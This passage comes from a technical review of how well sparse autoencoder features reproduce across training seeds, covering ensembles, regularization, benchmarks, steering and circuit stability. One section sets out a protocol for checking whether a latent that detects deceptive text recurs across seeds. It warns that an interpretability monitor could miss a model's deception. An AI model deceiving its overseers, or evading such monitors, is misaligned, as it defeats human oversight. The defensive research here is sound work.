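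Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between stability, which is agreement at the end of training, and stabilization, or convergence, which requires runs to start apart and move closer together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data led the runs to the same dictionary. To test for it, they tracked the distance between two runs throughout training, not only at the end.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 50 million tokens from layer 6 of Pythia 160M. They measured the distance between runs as 1 minus MMCS, the mean cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run. With the usual shared start, the archetypal runs stayed at a distance of zero throughout. When each run drew its own random weights and corrections, the distance began at 0.88, about what unrelated random directions would give, and fell to about 0.35. Plain TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.17,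 so the runs with the archetypal constraint ended about twice as far apart as those without it.

A second experiment gave a plain TopK SAE the same starting centres as the archetypal one. The distances here are 1 minus the mean cosine after Hungarian matching:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
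| Archetypal, shared centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement than the full archetypal method. The constraint also worsened reconstruction, especially on Pythia, where it left 24% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6% for the ordinary TopK SAE.

TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 activations reconstructed them almost equally well whether they started at the centres or at random. The runs that started at the centres learned dictionaries that were close to each other, while the runs with random starts learned dictionaries that were far apart. Many different dictionaries must therefore fit these activations about equally well, and the starting point largely determines which one a run learns.

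### What the critique leaves open

The experiments show that the reported 0.927 is not evidence of convergence, but they don't rule out that the archetypal constraint sometimes helps. Brzozowski and Chung used one set of hyperparameters, one layer of one language model and one class of images (rabbits). They tracked random starts only on Pythia, whereas the original claim was about image models. On Pythia they also used one centre per latent, compared with 16 in the DINOv2 result, so their decoder vectors had fewer centres to combine.

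The random start may also have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. If random weights are spread over thousands of centres, each weighted average lies close to the average of all the centres, far from any particular cluster. Those runs would need longer to find useful directions, and 50 million tokens is a short training run. A fairer test would repeat the clustering for each run on a different sample of activations, so that every run starts with sensible but different decoder vectors.

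The archetypal runs also gave different results in the two experiments on Pythia. They stayed at a distance of zero in the first but ended 0.170 apart in the second, although they began with shared centres in both. The difference is unexplained, but the experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, any of which could be responsible.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues still cited the archetypal constraint as improving consistency, but did not include it among their six baselines. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction, which fits the poor result on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung have a competing method, aligned training, but anyone can check their main objection against the published pseudocode, which initializes the weights as an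 identity matrix.

The pseudocode does not show whether the four published runs shared one clustering. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each run had used its own. The collage test measures one dictionary at a time, so it raises a separate question of whether the gain on that test comes from the constraint or the starting point. Training a plain TopK SAE from the same centres would answer this.

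### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Runs can also share a starting point without this being intended as a method. The Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly all used the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped Balagansky and colleagues match latents between neighbouring layers.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations in neighbouring layers are similar. If two SAEs start from the same weights and train on these similar activations, a given latent, say latent 500, may move in a similar direction in both. If the two latents match after training, it could be because both layers represent the same feature, because the latents started from the same weights, or both. Even if the feature is real, the shared starting weights may have determined which of several possible directions both SAEs use for it.

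Between two independent dictionaries of 16,384 latents, a matched pair would have the same index about once in 16,384 cases. If many matched pairs have the same index, the SAEs' shared initialization probably helped produce those matches. Retraining one of the two SAEs with a new seed would then show how many matches remain.

Low agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries is still informative, because a shared seed should raise agreement. The shared seed therefore does not explain why Leask and colleagues found latents in a wider Gemma Scope dictionary that were missing from a narrower one. But the collection cannot provide an estimate of how much dictionaries vary from seed to seed.

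### A penalty for disagreeing

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs at once and penalise differences between them. They call this mutual feature regularization. It is based on the idea that a latent found by several SAEs is more likely to represent a true feature.

They first tested this idea on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. The more similar a latent was to its match in another run, the more similar it tended to be to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. However, each SAE had about 5 or 15 latents, depending on its starting weights, that closely matched latents in the other run but no true feature. These latents were rarely active.

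The method has two parts. If too many latents are inactive early in training, the SAE restarts with new random weights. The loss for N SAEs also includes the penalty

α · average over all pairs of (1 − MMCS)

where α sets its strength. On the synthetic data, the full method recovered more of the true features than ordinary training. Much of the benefit may have come from the restarts, since adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

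For GPT-2 small, Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together, each with a different k. At k = 6, the method reduced reconstruction error by 17.5%, from 0.00160 to 0.00132. (The paper reports 21% because it divides by the new error instead of the old one.) The gain shrank as k rose, and at k = 30 the error was 8.6% higher than without the method. This may be because the penalty pulled SAEs with different sparsity levels towards a compromise that worked well only for the sparser ones.

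However, all of these SAEs were poor. When Marks and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, its next-token loss rose from 3.12 to between 9.4 and 10.8, with or without the method. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Training had used only 2 million tokens, or about 650 per latent. The results therefore provide little evidence about well-trained SAEs.

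The compute required grows quickly with the number and width of the SAEs. Training five SAEs takes at least five times the compute of training one, and the penalty compares every pair of dictionaries during training. A full comparison of two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each requires about 17 billion cosine similarities.

Agreement between SAEs trained this way cannot test the idea behind the method, because the loss directly rewards agreement. The nearest-neighbour rule also allows several latents to lower the penalty by moving towards the same partner. A better test would be to train two groups of SAEs, applying the penalty only within each group, and measure agreement between the groups.

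### Ensembles

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents from several runs instead of making the runs agree. They do this in two ways:

- In naive bagging, they train J SAEs from different random weights and average the reconstructions. This is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all J dictionaries, with every activation divided by J.
- In boosting, they train one SAE, then a second on the error that the first leaves, then a third on what still remains. The final reconstruction is the sum.

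Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies randomly between runs. If the expected squared size of that part is V for one SAE, it is V/J for the average of J independent SAEs. Averaging does not change the error that all runs share. Boosting can reduce this shared error too, because each new SAE trains on it directly.

Gadgil and colleagues combined eight SAEs at a time and compared the result with a single SAE of the same total width. They built five ensembles of each kind. Their stability score takes each latent's highest cosine with any latent in the other four runs, then averages over latents:

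| Model | One ordinary SAE | Bagging | Boosting | One wide SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.372 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.268 |

The paper emphasises the comparison with the wide SAE, an unusually weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 10,000 to a million random directions has a cosine of about 0.15 to 0.19, so the wide Pythia SAE agreed with its other runs barely more than chance. This SAE also had about as many active latents per token as the whole boosted ensemble, and other studies found that agreement falls as the number of active latents rises.

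Bagging raised the score by only 0.04 to 0.05 over one ordinary SAE, and the method of counting can explain this gain. Bagging leaves the latents unchanged but compares each one with more SAEs, since the four other runs now contain 32 SAEs instead of four. A latent that recurs in one in ten SAEs has a 34% chance of a match in at least one of four SAEs and a 97% chance in at least one of 32. The higher score is therefore no evidence that bagging makes individual latents more reproducible.

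Both methods improve reconstruction. On Pythia 160M, bagging raised explained variance from 0.906 to 0.929 and boosting raised it to 0.998, though both use many more active latents per token than a single SAE.

Bagging also fills the dictionary with near-copies, which makes a concept harder to remove. One benchmark deletes the latents most closely tied to a concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse. On Pythia 160M, an ordinary SAE scored 0.264, the boosted ensemble 0.270 and the bagged ensemble 0.016. The bagged ensemble probably scored so low because deleting a fixed number of latents left near-copies of them in place.

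On one H100 GPU, an ordinary Pythia SAE took under 6 hours to train, a bagged ensemble about 46 and a boosted one about 48. For Gemma 2 2B, the times were 11, 89 and 125 hours. Bagging can train its SAEs on eight GPUs at once, but boosting has to train them one after another.

### A dictionary built from recurring latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also combine separate runs, but they remove near-copies and keep the dictionary at its original width. Their procedure has four steps:

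1. They train several SAEs from different random weights.
2. They go through all the latents in order and add each one to a pool, unless its cosine with a latent already in the pool is 0.7 or higher.
3. They estimate how often each pooled latent reappears across the runs and choose the 16,384 that reappear most.
4. They start a new SAE from these latents and train it on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE reached nearly the same explained variance as the original ones and had fewer unstable latents. SAEs that started from the least recurrent latents did much worse, even worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same short time.

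On benchmarks, the pooled dictionary performed about as well as a standard one. Its individual latents identified concepts slightly better (0.673 against 0.656), and its automatic explanations scored higher (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests that remove concepts (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090 against 0.107).

The pool does not contain enough highly stable latents to fill a dictionary. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 8,600 of an SAE's 16,384 latents were stable. Other runs mostly contain the same stable latents, so removing near-copies from the pool leaves only about 8,600. Latents that recur less often have to fill the remaining places, and in one example the selection included latents with a reappearance probability of only about 0.3.

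Almost all of the compute goes into the source runs. In the main setup, each run uses 1 billion tokens, so a pool from ten runs takes about ten times as much compute as one SAE, and the final training adds only 0.2% of one run. A modest number of runs was enough to remove most unstable latents from the selection. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that they avoided a trade-off between stability and reconstruction only by combining runs, and have not shown that a single run can do the same.

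It is still unclear how reproducible the pooled dictionary is. The selection uses reappearance estimates from the same runs that supply the latents, which favours latents that recurred by luck. With four runs, a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 34% chance of matching in all three others and looking perfectly stable. Building one dictionary from half of the 96 runs and comparing it with one built from the other half would measure its reproducibility directly.

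### When pooling is sound

Pooling is easiest to justify when the goal is to find as many candidate features as possible. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs on Pythia 160M, each run had roughly 11,500 latents that the other eight lacked. Someone looking for a rare feature should keep these latents in the pool. Each promising latent still needs its own test on the model, such as ablation, because appearing in the pool is not evidence that it represents anything.

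If the goal is instead to identify reproducible latents, the source runs must start independently and should not share information during training. Researchers should also test the latents on different runs from those used to select them. With 20 runs, for example, a researcher could choose latents from ten and report how often they reappear in the other ten. The same check works for archetypal SAEs or mutual feature regularization, as long as the comparison runs share neither the starting centres nor the penalty.

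In both cases, the rule for removing near-copies may discard distinct features, because many pairs of latents with cosines above 0.7 had different effects in Li's ablation tests. If a pool keeps only the first latent of each such pair, the order of the runs determines which one is discarded. A higher threshold would keep more distinct features but also more duplicates.

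## Whether findings hold when the dictionary is retrained

A conclusion about a model can still hold after the dictionary is retrained, even if the latents that supported it do not reappear. Suppose one run has a latent for French text, while a second has separate latents for French verbs and French nouns. The runs share no latent for French, but researchers using either could correctly conclude that the model distinguishes French from other languages. A finding can also fail to hold even when the latent does reappear, for example if removing it has a different effect in each run.

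How much a new seed matters depends on the kind of claim. Barez and colleagues think instability makes claims about individual latents, in particular, unreliable. They recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

### Descriptions of latents

Researchers usually summarise a latent in a short description, often written by another language model. The full ratings from Song and colleagues, who compared explanations of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10, show how often these descriptions carry over to a second run:

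| Cosine of the pair | Pairs | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The average rating, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 7.5, so most descriptions would still hold with a new seed. But one latent in six falls into the lower four groups, where the average is 3.6.

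The top group runs from 0.58 to 1, which is too broad to show where meanings start to diverge, and its rating comes from only 20 sampled pairs. Song and colleagues also call explanation similarity only a partial proxy for how useful a latent is in steering or circuit analysis.

Li wanted to know whether latents in image models have the same labels across seeds when their ablation effects replicate. The available object annotations provided labels for too few latents to answer this.

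### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score can stay almost the same while most of the latents change. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on random subsets of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with a baseline trained on 500 million. They used four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, and scored them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. These are the scores for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and k = 80, where higher is better:

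| Test | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving next-token predictions | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Changing one attribute but not others | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
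| Unlearning a topic | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

With 5 million activations, the SAE came close to the baseline on every test except unlearning, but only about 2% of BatchTopK latents on Gemma matched the baseline. With 50 million, the overlap was still only 29% on Gemma, 18% on Qwen and 15% on Pythia.

The scores can stay steady because several of these tests search each dictionary separately. The single-latent test, for example, picks the latent in each dictionary that seems best suited to the concept. A steady score means that every dictionary has a suitable latent, though not necessarily the same one.

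Ghosh and colleagues also found that the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million activations differed from the baseline by a statistically significant amount only on unlearning. But their test compared only four pairs of SAEs (two widths and two values of k), so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

It is also unclear whether the smaller runs had less varied data, less training or both. The paper states that all runs took the same number of training steps and that each activation was used once. These statements cannot both be true, because at a batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. Comparing two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds would show how much of the mismatch occurs even between runs of the same size.

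Each score in the table comes from a single SAE, so some of the differences may be due to the seed alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench for seed noise, among other things, and cites earlier work to argue that such scores overstate how well SAEs do on practical tasks. Without repeated runs, small differences like those in the table are weak grounds for preferring one SAE to another.

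### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. At a fixed strength, it does not use the encoder, so only the decoder vectors need to agree. If a latent's partner in another run has a decoder cosine of c with it, steering with the partner at strength α moves the activation by

αc in the original direction and α√(1 − c²) in a perpendicular direction

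If two matched features have a cosine similarity of 0.95, steering with one in place of the other also pushes the model in a perpendicular direction, about a third as strongly as in the intended direction. At the usual matching threshold of 0.7, the two pushes are about equal, so a pair that barely counts as a match could steer the model quite differently.

Jedryszek and Crook tested steering on Pythia 70M, using TopK SAEs with and without the weight penalty that raised overlap across seeds. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and steered with each latent on three prompts. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered text on a five-point scale, where 3 meant both were equally related to the latent's expected concept. They counted a score of 4 or 5 as success.

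The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but these rates cover only latents with a valid explanation. Without the penalty, all 300 latents had one. With it, only 185 of 300 did. If the other 115 had failed on every prompt, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

This comparison also used separate samples of latents, not matched pairs from different seeds. The penalty may make latents both more reproducible and easier to steer with, but the experiment does not test whether steering with the matching latent from another run would have the same effect.

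Li did compare matched pairs, but he tested ablation and used image models. Between 12% and 70% of partners reproduced the original effect, depending on the model, layer and width. These shares depend only moderately on how strict the test is. In the two DINOv2 settings, they were 7.5% and 61% when he lowered the permitted error from 0.25 to 0.1, and 16% and 75% when he raised it to 0.5. The overall range was similar, 13% to 69%, when he measured only the single vector a classifier would use for the whole image.

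Some failures may matter little, since stable latents carry most of the signal GPT-2 needs for its typical predictions, as Gerasimov and colleagues found.

### Where a computation happens

Some conclusions are about where an effect occurs, regardless of which latent causes it. *PhysSAE* trained SAEs on networks that solve physics equations over a region of space and time, then removed latents one at a time and measured what fraction of the region contained 80% of the resulting change in the solution. The fraction averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components, a standard alternative, so removing a latent had a more local effect than removing a principal component.

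SAEs trained with different seeds learned largely different dictionaries. Matched latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.353, compared with at most about 0.27 for random directions, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The researchers nevertheless describe the localisation as stable and conclude that it is a property of the network, independent of any particular SAE.

Their experiments do not test this across SAE seeds. They trained three networks for each equation and three SAEs on each network, but the published procedure computes the interventions with only the first SAE for each network. The stability claim is about the three networks. Comparing networks also compares different dictionaries, so stable results would be indirect evidence. But the paper claims a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, while the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads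 may include differences between physical quantities as well as between networks, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim.

Even a stable fraction would be weak evidence that the runs had found the same physics, because two dictionaries with no latents in common could have the same average. The network's output is a linear function of the layer studied, so removing a latent changes the solution at each point by a constant times the latent's activation there. A latent that is active in few places therefore has a local effect, and the sparsity penalty encourages such latents in every run.

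A control experiment also gives little reason to link the local effects to physics. The researchers compared latents that tracked a physical quantity with similarly active latents that did not. The controls had more local effects on four of the six equations, by the paper's definition. Repeating the interventions with the other two SAEs would at least test stability directly, and it would take little compute, since all the experiments together took 1.2 hours on one GPU.

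Arithmetic is a better example of a location that holds across dictionaries. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for this computation in three public transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The latents with strong effects on addition were close copies of the known neurons. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This result may recur because the neurons are part of the model and don't change when a transcoder is retrained.

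### Circuits built from latents

A circuit is harder to reproduce than a single latent because all of its parts have to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, a latent had a match in another run about 75% of the time. If latents recurred independently at that rate, both latents in a connected pair would recur in 56% of new runs, and all the latents in a chain of four would recur in 32%. Circuits may recur more often than this if they mostly use strongly active latents, which tend to be more stable.

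*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how much of a circuit carries over between seeds. An attribution graph records how much each latent in one layer contributes to each latent in a later layer. The study translates a graph from one seed's latents into another's and scores how much of the original it recovers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an empty graph.

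Pairing latents one to one scored only 0.22, while writing each latent's vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from the other seed's dictionary scored 0.57. Much of the circuit was therefore present in the second dictionary, but spread over different combinations of latents.

Selecting latents caused a further loss. Weighted sums gave a recovery score of 0.85 for the part of the graph that used the first run's selected latents. The score fell by 0.38, to 0.47, when the second run's graph kept only its own selected latents. For SAEs that differed in data order, it fell by 0.34. Two researchers who each draw a graph from their own run could therefore see quite different circuits even if their dictionaries contain similar information.

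Shabalin and Piotrowski's work suggests that the parts of a circuit most likely to recur are latents that closely copy single neurons. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a match in the other run, and 78% of these were such copies. In transcoders with a million latents, only 22,000 had a match. Matched latents accounted for 30% of all activations in the narrow transcoders and 14% in the widest, so most of the activity available to a circuit came from latents specific to one run.

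Many of the other latents had learned little. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents, the median cosine similarity between a latent's weights and its random starting weights was 0.48 for latents that did not copy a neuron and close to zero for those that did.

The later parts of a circuit may therefore be easier to reproduce than the earlier ones. Neuron copies made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of layers for all but one of the public transcoders tested. In early layers, they made up at most a third. No one appears to have retrained the dictionary behind a published circuit and rebuilt that circuit from scratch.

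Claims that a circuit is stable across seeds sometimes refer to seeds that don't affect dictionary training. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varies the seed that selects the example texts and keeps the SAEs fixed. It reports that 58–77% of the connections found in either of two circuits appear in both, and that the resulting steering vectors have cosine similarities of 0.90–0.97. This suggests that averaging over many latents makes a steering vector less sensitive to the exact circuit, but not that the circuit or the vector would survive retraining the SAEs.

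### Checking a latent for deceptive text

No published study appears to have tested whether a safety-relevant latent, such as one for deception, recurs across SAE seeds. The benchmark scores above also give no direct evidence on whether unlearning results hold across seeds, because they come from SAEs trained on different amounts of data. Song and colleagues warn that if instability is severe, results from steering, unlearning, bias removal and ablation could be artefacts of the seed.

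Suppose a researcher finds a latent that fires on deceptive text, and removing it makes the model give fewer deceptive answers. To check both findings, she trains three more SAEs on the same activations, each from its own random weights. Before looking at them, she sets aside new test passages. These include deceptive statements, honest statements on the same topics, and honest text about deception, such as news reports of fraud. She then makes four checks in each new run:

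1. She finds the latent's partner using both the encoder and decoder vectors, and measures how strongly the two latents' activations correlate on the test passages.
2. She checks whether the partner separates deceptive from honest passages as well as the original does.
3. She removes the original and its partner separately and compares how the model's answers change. As a control, she also removes unrelated latents that are about equally active.
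4. If the partner fails, she searches the new dictionary for another latent, or a small group, that separates the passages and has the same effect when removed.

| Result in the three new runs | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The partner passes every time | Neither finding seems to depend on the seed |
| The partner fires on the same passages, but removing it has a different effect | The description holds, but the causal claim applies only to the original latent |
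| No single partner passes, but a small group does | The information recurs, so the claim should be about the group |
| The partner passes in only one or two runs | SAEs can find the latent but often miss or divide it, and more runs would show how often |
| Nothing passes in any run | The original latent is an accident of its run, or the other three runs missed something real |

Three runs leave considerable uncertainty about how reliably a single latent recurs. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the mean similarity of whole dictionaries, but that mean is taken over thousands of latents. A single latent with a 60% chance of a match in each run would match in all three 22% of the time and in none 6% of the time. If reappearance probabilities were distributed as in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, about five in six latents that matched in all three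 runs would recur in nearly every run.

The latent could pass every time without representing deception, because all four SAEs could have learned a latent for fictional dialogue or talk about crime. This is why the test passages include honest text about deception. Failing the third check would be common. In Li's three settings, only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents had effects that carried over to all four other runs.

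If no latent passes in any run, the original latent is still worth testing on the new passages. Ablation changes the language model's own activations, so its effect does not depend on what other SAEs contain. If removing the latent reduces deceptive answers more than removing the controls does, its direction affects the model's behavior and the other three runs did not find it. Otherwise, the original result was probably a coincidence, which is easy to find when searching thousands of latents.

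If she only wants to detect deceptive text, she should also train a simple classifier on the raw activations, which requires no SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites earlier work in which logistic regression outperformed classifiers built from SAE latents. She should also search each new run for deception latents that the first run lacks. Otherwise, when the first run's deception latents don't activate, she could conclude that the model is being honest even though it is deceiving in a way that only another run's latents detect.

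## What instability implies about the model's own units

Many researchers hope that a dictionary lists the units with which a language model itself computes. Disagreement between runs is the basis of an argument against this hope:

1. The model has one set of units, each of them a direction in activation space.
2. SAEs find that set.
3. Independent SAEs trained on the same activations should therefore find the same directions.
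4. They often find different ones.

Either the model has no such set, or SAEs fail to find it, or both. The argument does not settle which, and the main responses to it disagree on this point.

### Whether there is one set to find

A few months before Paulo and Belrose published their results, Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questioned whether such a set exists. He distinguished a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that models represent many things as directions, which he considered well supported. The strong claim is that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions. If the strong claim is true, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. Finding thousands of latents with clear meanings supports only the weak claim.

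Smith's main objection to the strong claim, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it in any one place. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because a search many moves deep led to better positions. This preference is real, even though the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere in the system. If a language model had a goal in this sense, no dictionary would contain a latent for it, even if dictionaries from different runs agreed closely.

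In a comment under the essay, Smith wrote that the strong claim seems to predict that a wide or well-tuned SAE will converge on one true set of features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Korznikov and colleagues have since found some in their equal-frequency test, where TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. They built the test data from fixed directions, though, so the result shows that SAEs can find a single set where one exists, but not that a language model has one.

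### A useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. They compare finding features to sorting the space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, two runs can divide legal language differently without contradicting each other. Barez and colleagues similarly advise presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

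The view's main strength is that it holds whichever assumption fails, but for the same reason it is not evidence that the model lacks a single set of units. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima in the SAE's loss, where training can get stuck even when the data have only one correct dictionary.

The usual benchmarks are poor evidence that dictionaries are useful. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with parts of them held at or near random values. In one version, they froze the decoder vectors at their random starting directions, so two seeds would share practically no latents. In another, they let the vectors move only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above. In a third, they froze the encoder. These baselines scored 0.87 for automatic explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69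 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one attribute of the model's knowledge. To show that the learned directions are useful, researchers need tasks on which trained dictionaries clearly beat these baselines.

### Faulty training

Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature across runs is unlikely, but think better training choices can fix much of the problem. They respond to the pragmatic view, which holds that a decomposition only needs to be useful, by arguing that even a useful decomposition is more valuable to science when its parts are stable.

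The best evidence for their position is that agreement varies greatly even when the language model stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a far larger share of latents was stable in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, fell between them, with 72% of its latents stable. Whatever units GPT-2 has, they were the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from the SAEs.

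However, raising agreement does not necessarily bring a dictionary closer to the model's units. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns the same directions every time as long as no two explain equal variance. It can return at most 768 directions for GPT-2 small, and few researchers would consider those the model's concepts.

Gerasimov and colleagues also raised agreement by changing what counts as an error. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, they minimised

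rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

With α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. A larger α gives more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. Raising α could reduce the share of unstable latents, but explained variance fell substantially. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because explained variance is still measured with the ordinary squared error. The dictionary depends on which errors the researcher chooses to penalise, and these may not be the errors that matter for the model's computation.

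### Units larger than one direction

Perhaps the model does have definite units, but some of them are not single directions. Gerasimov and colleagues point to subspaces that several unstable latents share, and Bhalla and colleagues to curved regions. The latter write an activation as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where mᵢ is a position within the region for concept i, such as a particular day of the week, and fᵢ places it in activation space. Only a few concepts contribute to any one activation. If every region is a straight ray, this becomes the usual sum of directions. The model could have one fixed set of regions that each SAE run divides differently.

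This account predicts that latents that don't match individually across runs should form groups that do. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues record which latents are active on each input and fit an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other. On artificial data, the resulting groups corresponded to the known shapes.

Nobody appears to have checked whether groups found this way match across seeds. If they matched and together reconstructed the same regions, that would be good evidence for units larger than one direction.

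### Samples from a larger set

Another reply is that SAEs find real units, but each run finds only some of them, so two runs could differ and both be right. Gadgil and colleagues start from this idea when they combine several SAEs.

The nine runs on Pythia 160M rule out the simplest version, in which every unit is equally likely to appear in a run, but a version with common and rare units fits them. Suppose a share s of each dictionary is a core that every run finds, and the rest is a random sample from a large pool, each member of which has a chance q of appearing in a given run. The results from Paulo and Belrose, a 42% overlap between two runs and 35% of latents with no match in any of eight others, then require

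s + (1 − s)q = 0.42

(1 − s)(1 − q)⁸ = 0.35

The solution is s ≈ 0.38 and q ≈ 0.07. About 12,300 of the 32,768 latents would belong to the core, and the other 20,400 would come from a pool of roughly 290,000. The nine runs are therefore consistent with the sampling reply, but it would take about 175 runs for the expected number of missing units to fall below one.

More runs could test this version, which predicts that the unmatched share would fall to about 15% with 20 other runs and 2% with 50. The trend that Paulo and Belrose fitted levels off above zero instead. A plateau would mean that the pool is far larger than estimated or that the unmatched latents do not come from a fixed set. In the second case, they could be accidents of the starting weights, for example, or arbitrary positions on a curve.

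Many unmatched latents have clear explanations, but a clear explanation does not establish whether a latent is real. A better test is to add the unmatched latent to an SAE from another run and see whether the reconstruction error falls. Leask and colleagues used this method with SAEs of different widths.

### Recurrence on an untrained GPT-2

Recurrence might still prove that a latent is real, even though failure to recur does not prove that it is unreal. Gerasimov and colleagues tested part of this idea using a version of their GPT-2 with random weights. They call it a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Far fewer latents were stable in the random model than in the trained one, so SAE training does not produce frequent recurrence from just any activations.

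Automatic explanations did not reliably identify the random model. Gerasimov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, explain each latent and then predict which new passages would activate it. Latents from the random GPT-2 could still score highly. But the test may be lenient, because the paper describes each latent as firing in about 12 of the 14 test passages, so a model that always answered yes would score about 0.86.

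*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a different scoring method on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Explanations of latents from trained and random models often scored about equally well, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced every token's embedding (its input vector) with fresh noise at each occurrence.

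An untrained network still receives real text, and the same word enters it as the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things.

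The GPT-2 control shows that recurrence depends on something the model learned in training, but it doesn't show what. One of the random models in Heap and colleagues' study could narrow this down, because it keeps the trained token embeddings and replaces all other weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance. If many latents recurred in that model, they would probably reflect the embeddings rather than anything the later layers had learned to compute. Matching the variance also matters, because the variance-matched models resembled trained ones more than a freshly initialised network did on the usual SAE measures.

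### What else can make a latent recur

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary but not sufficient for finding true concepts. All runs use the same activations and training objective, so they can also produce the same errors.

For example, if the dictionary has room, the pressure for sparsity favours a combined latent such as "blue square" in every run. This latent could recur even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

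The training text can have a similar effect. SAEs favour common features, as Korznikov and colleagues found on synthetic data, so latents that recur may reflect what is common in the training text. Those features may not be the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour.

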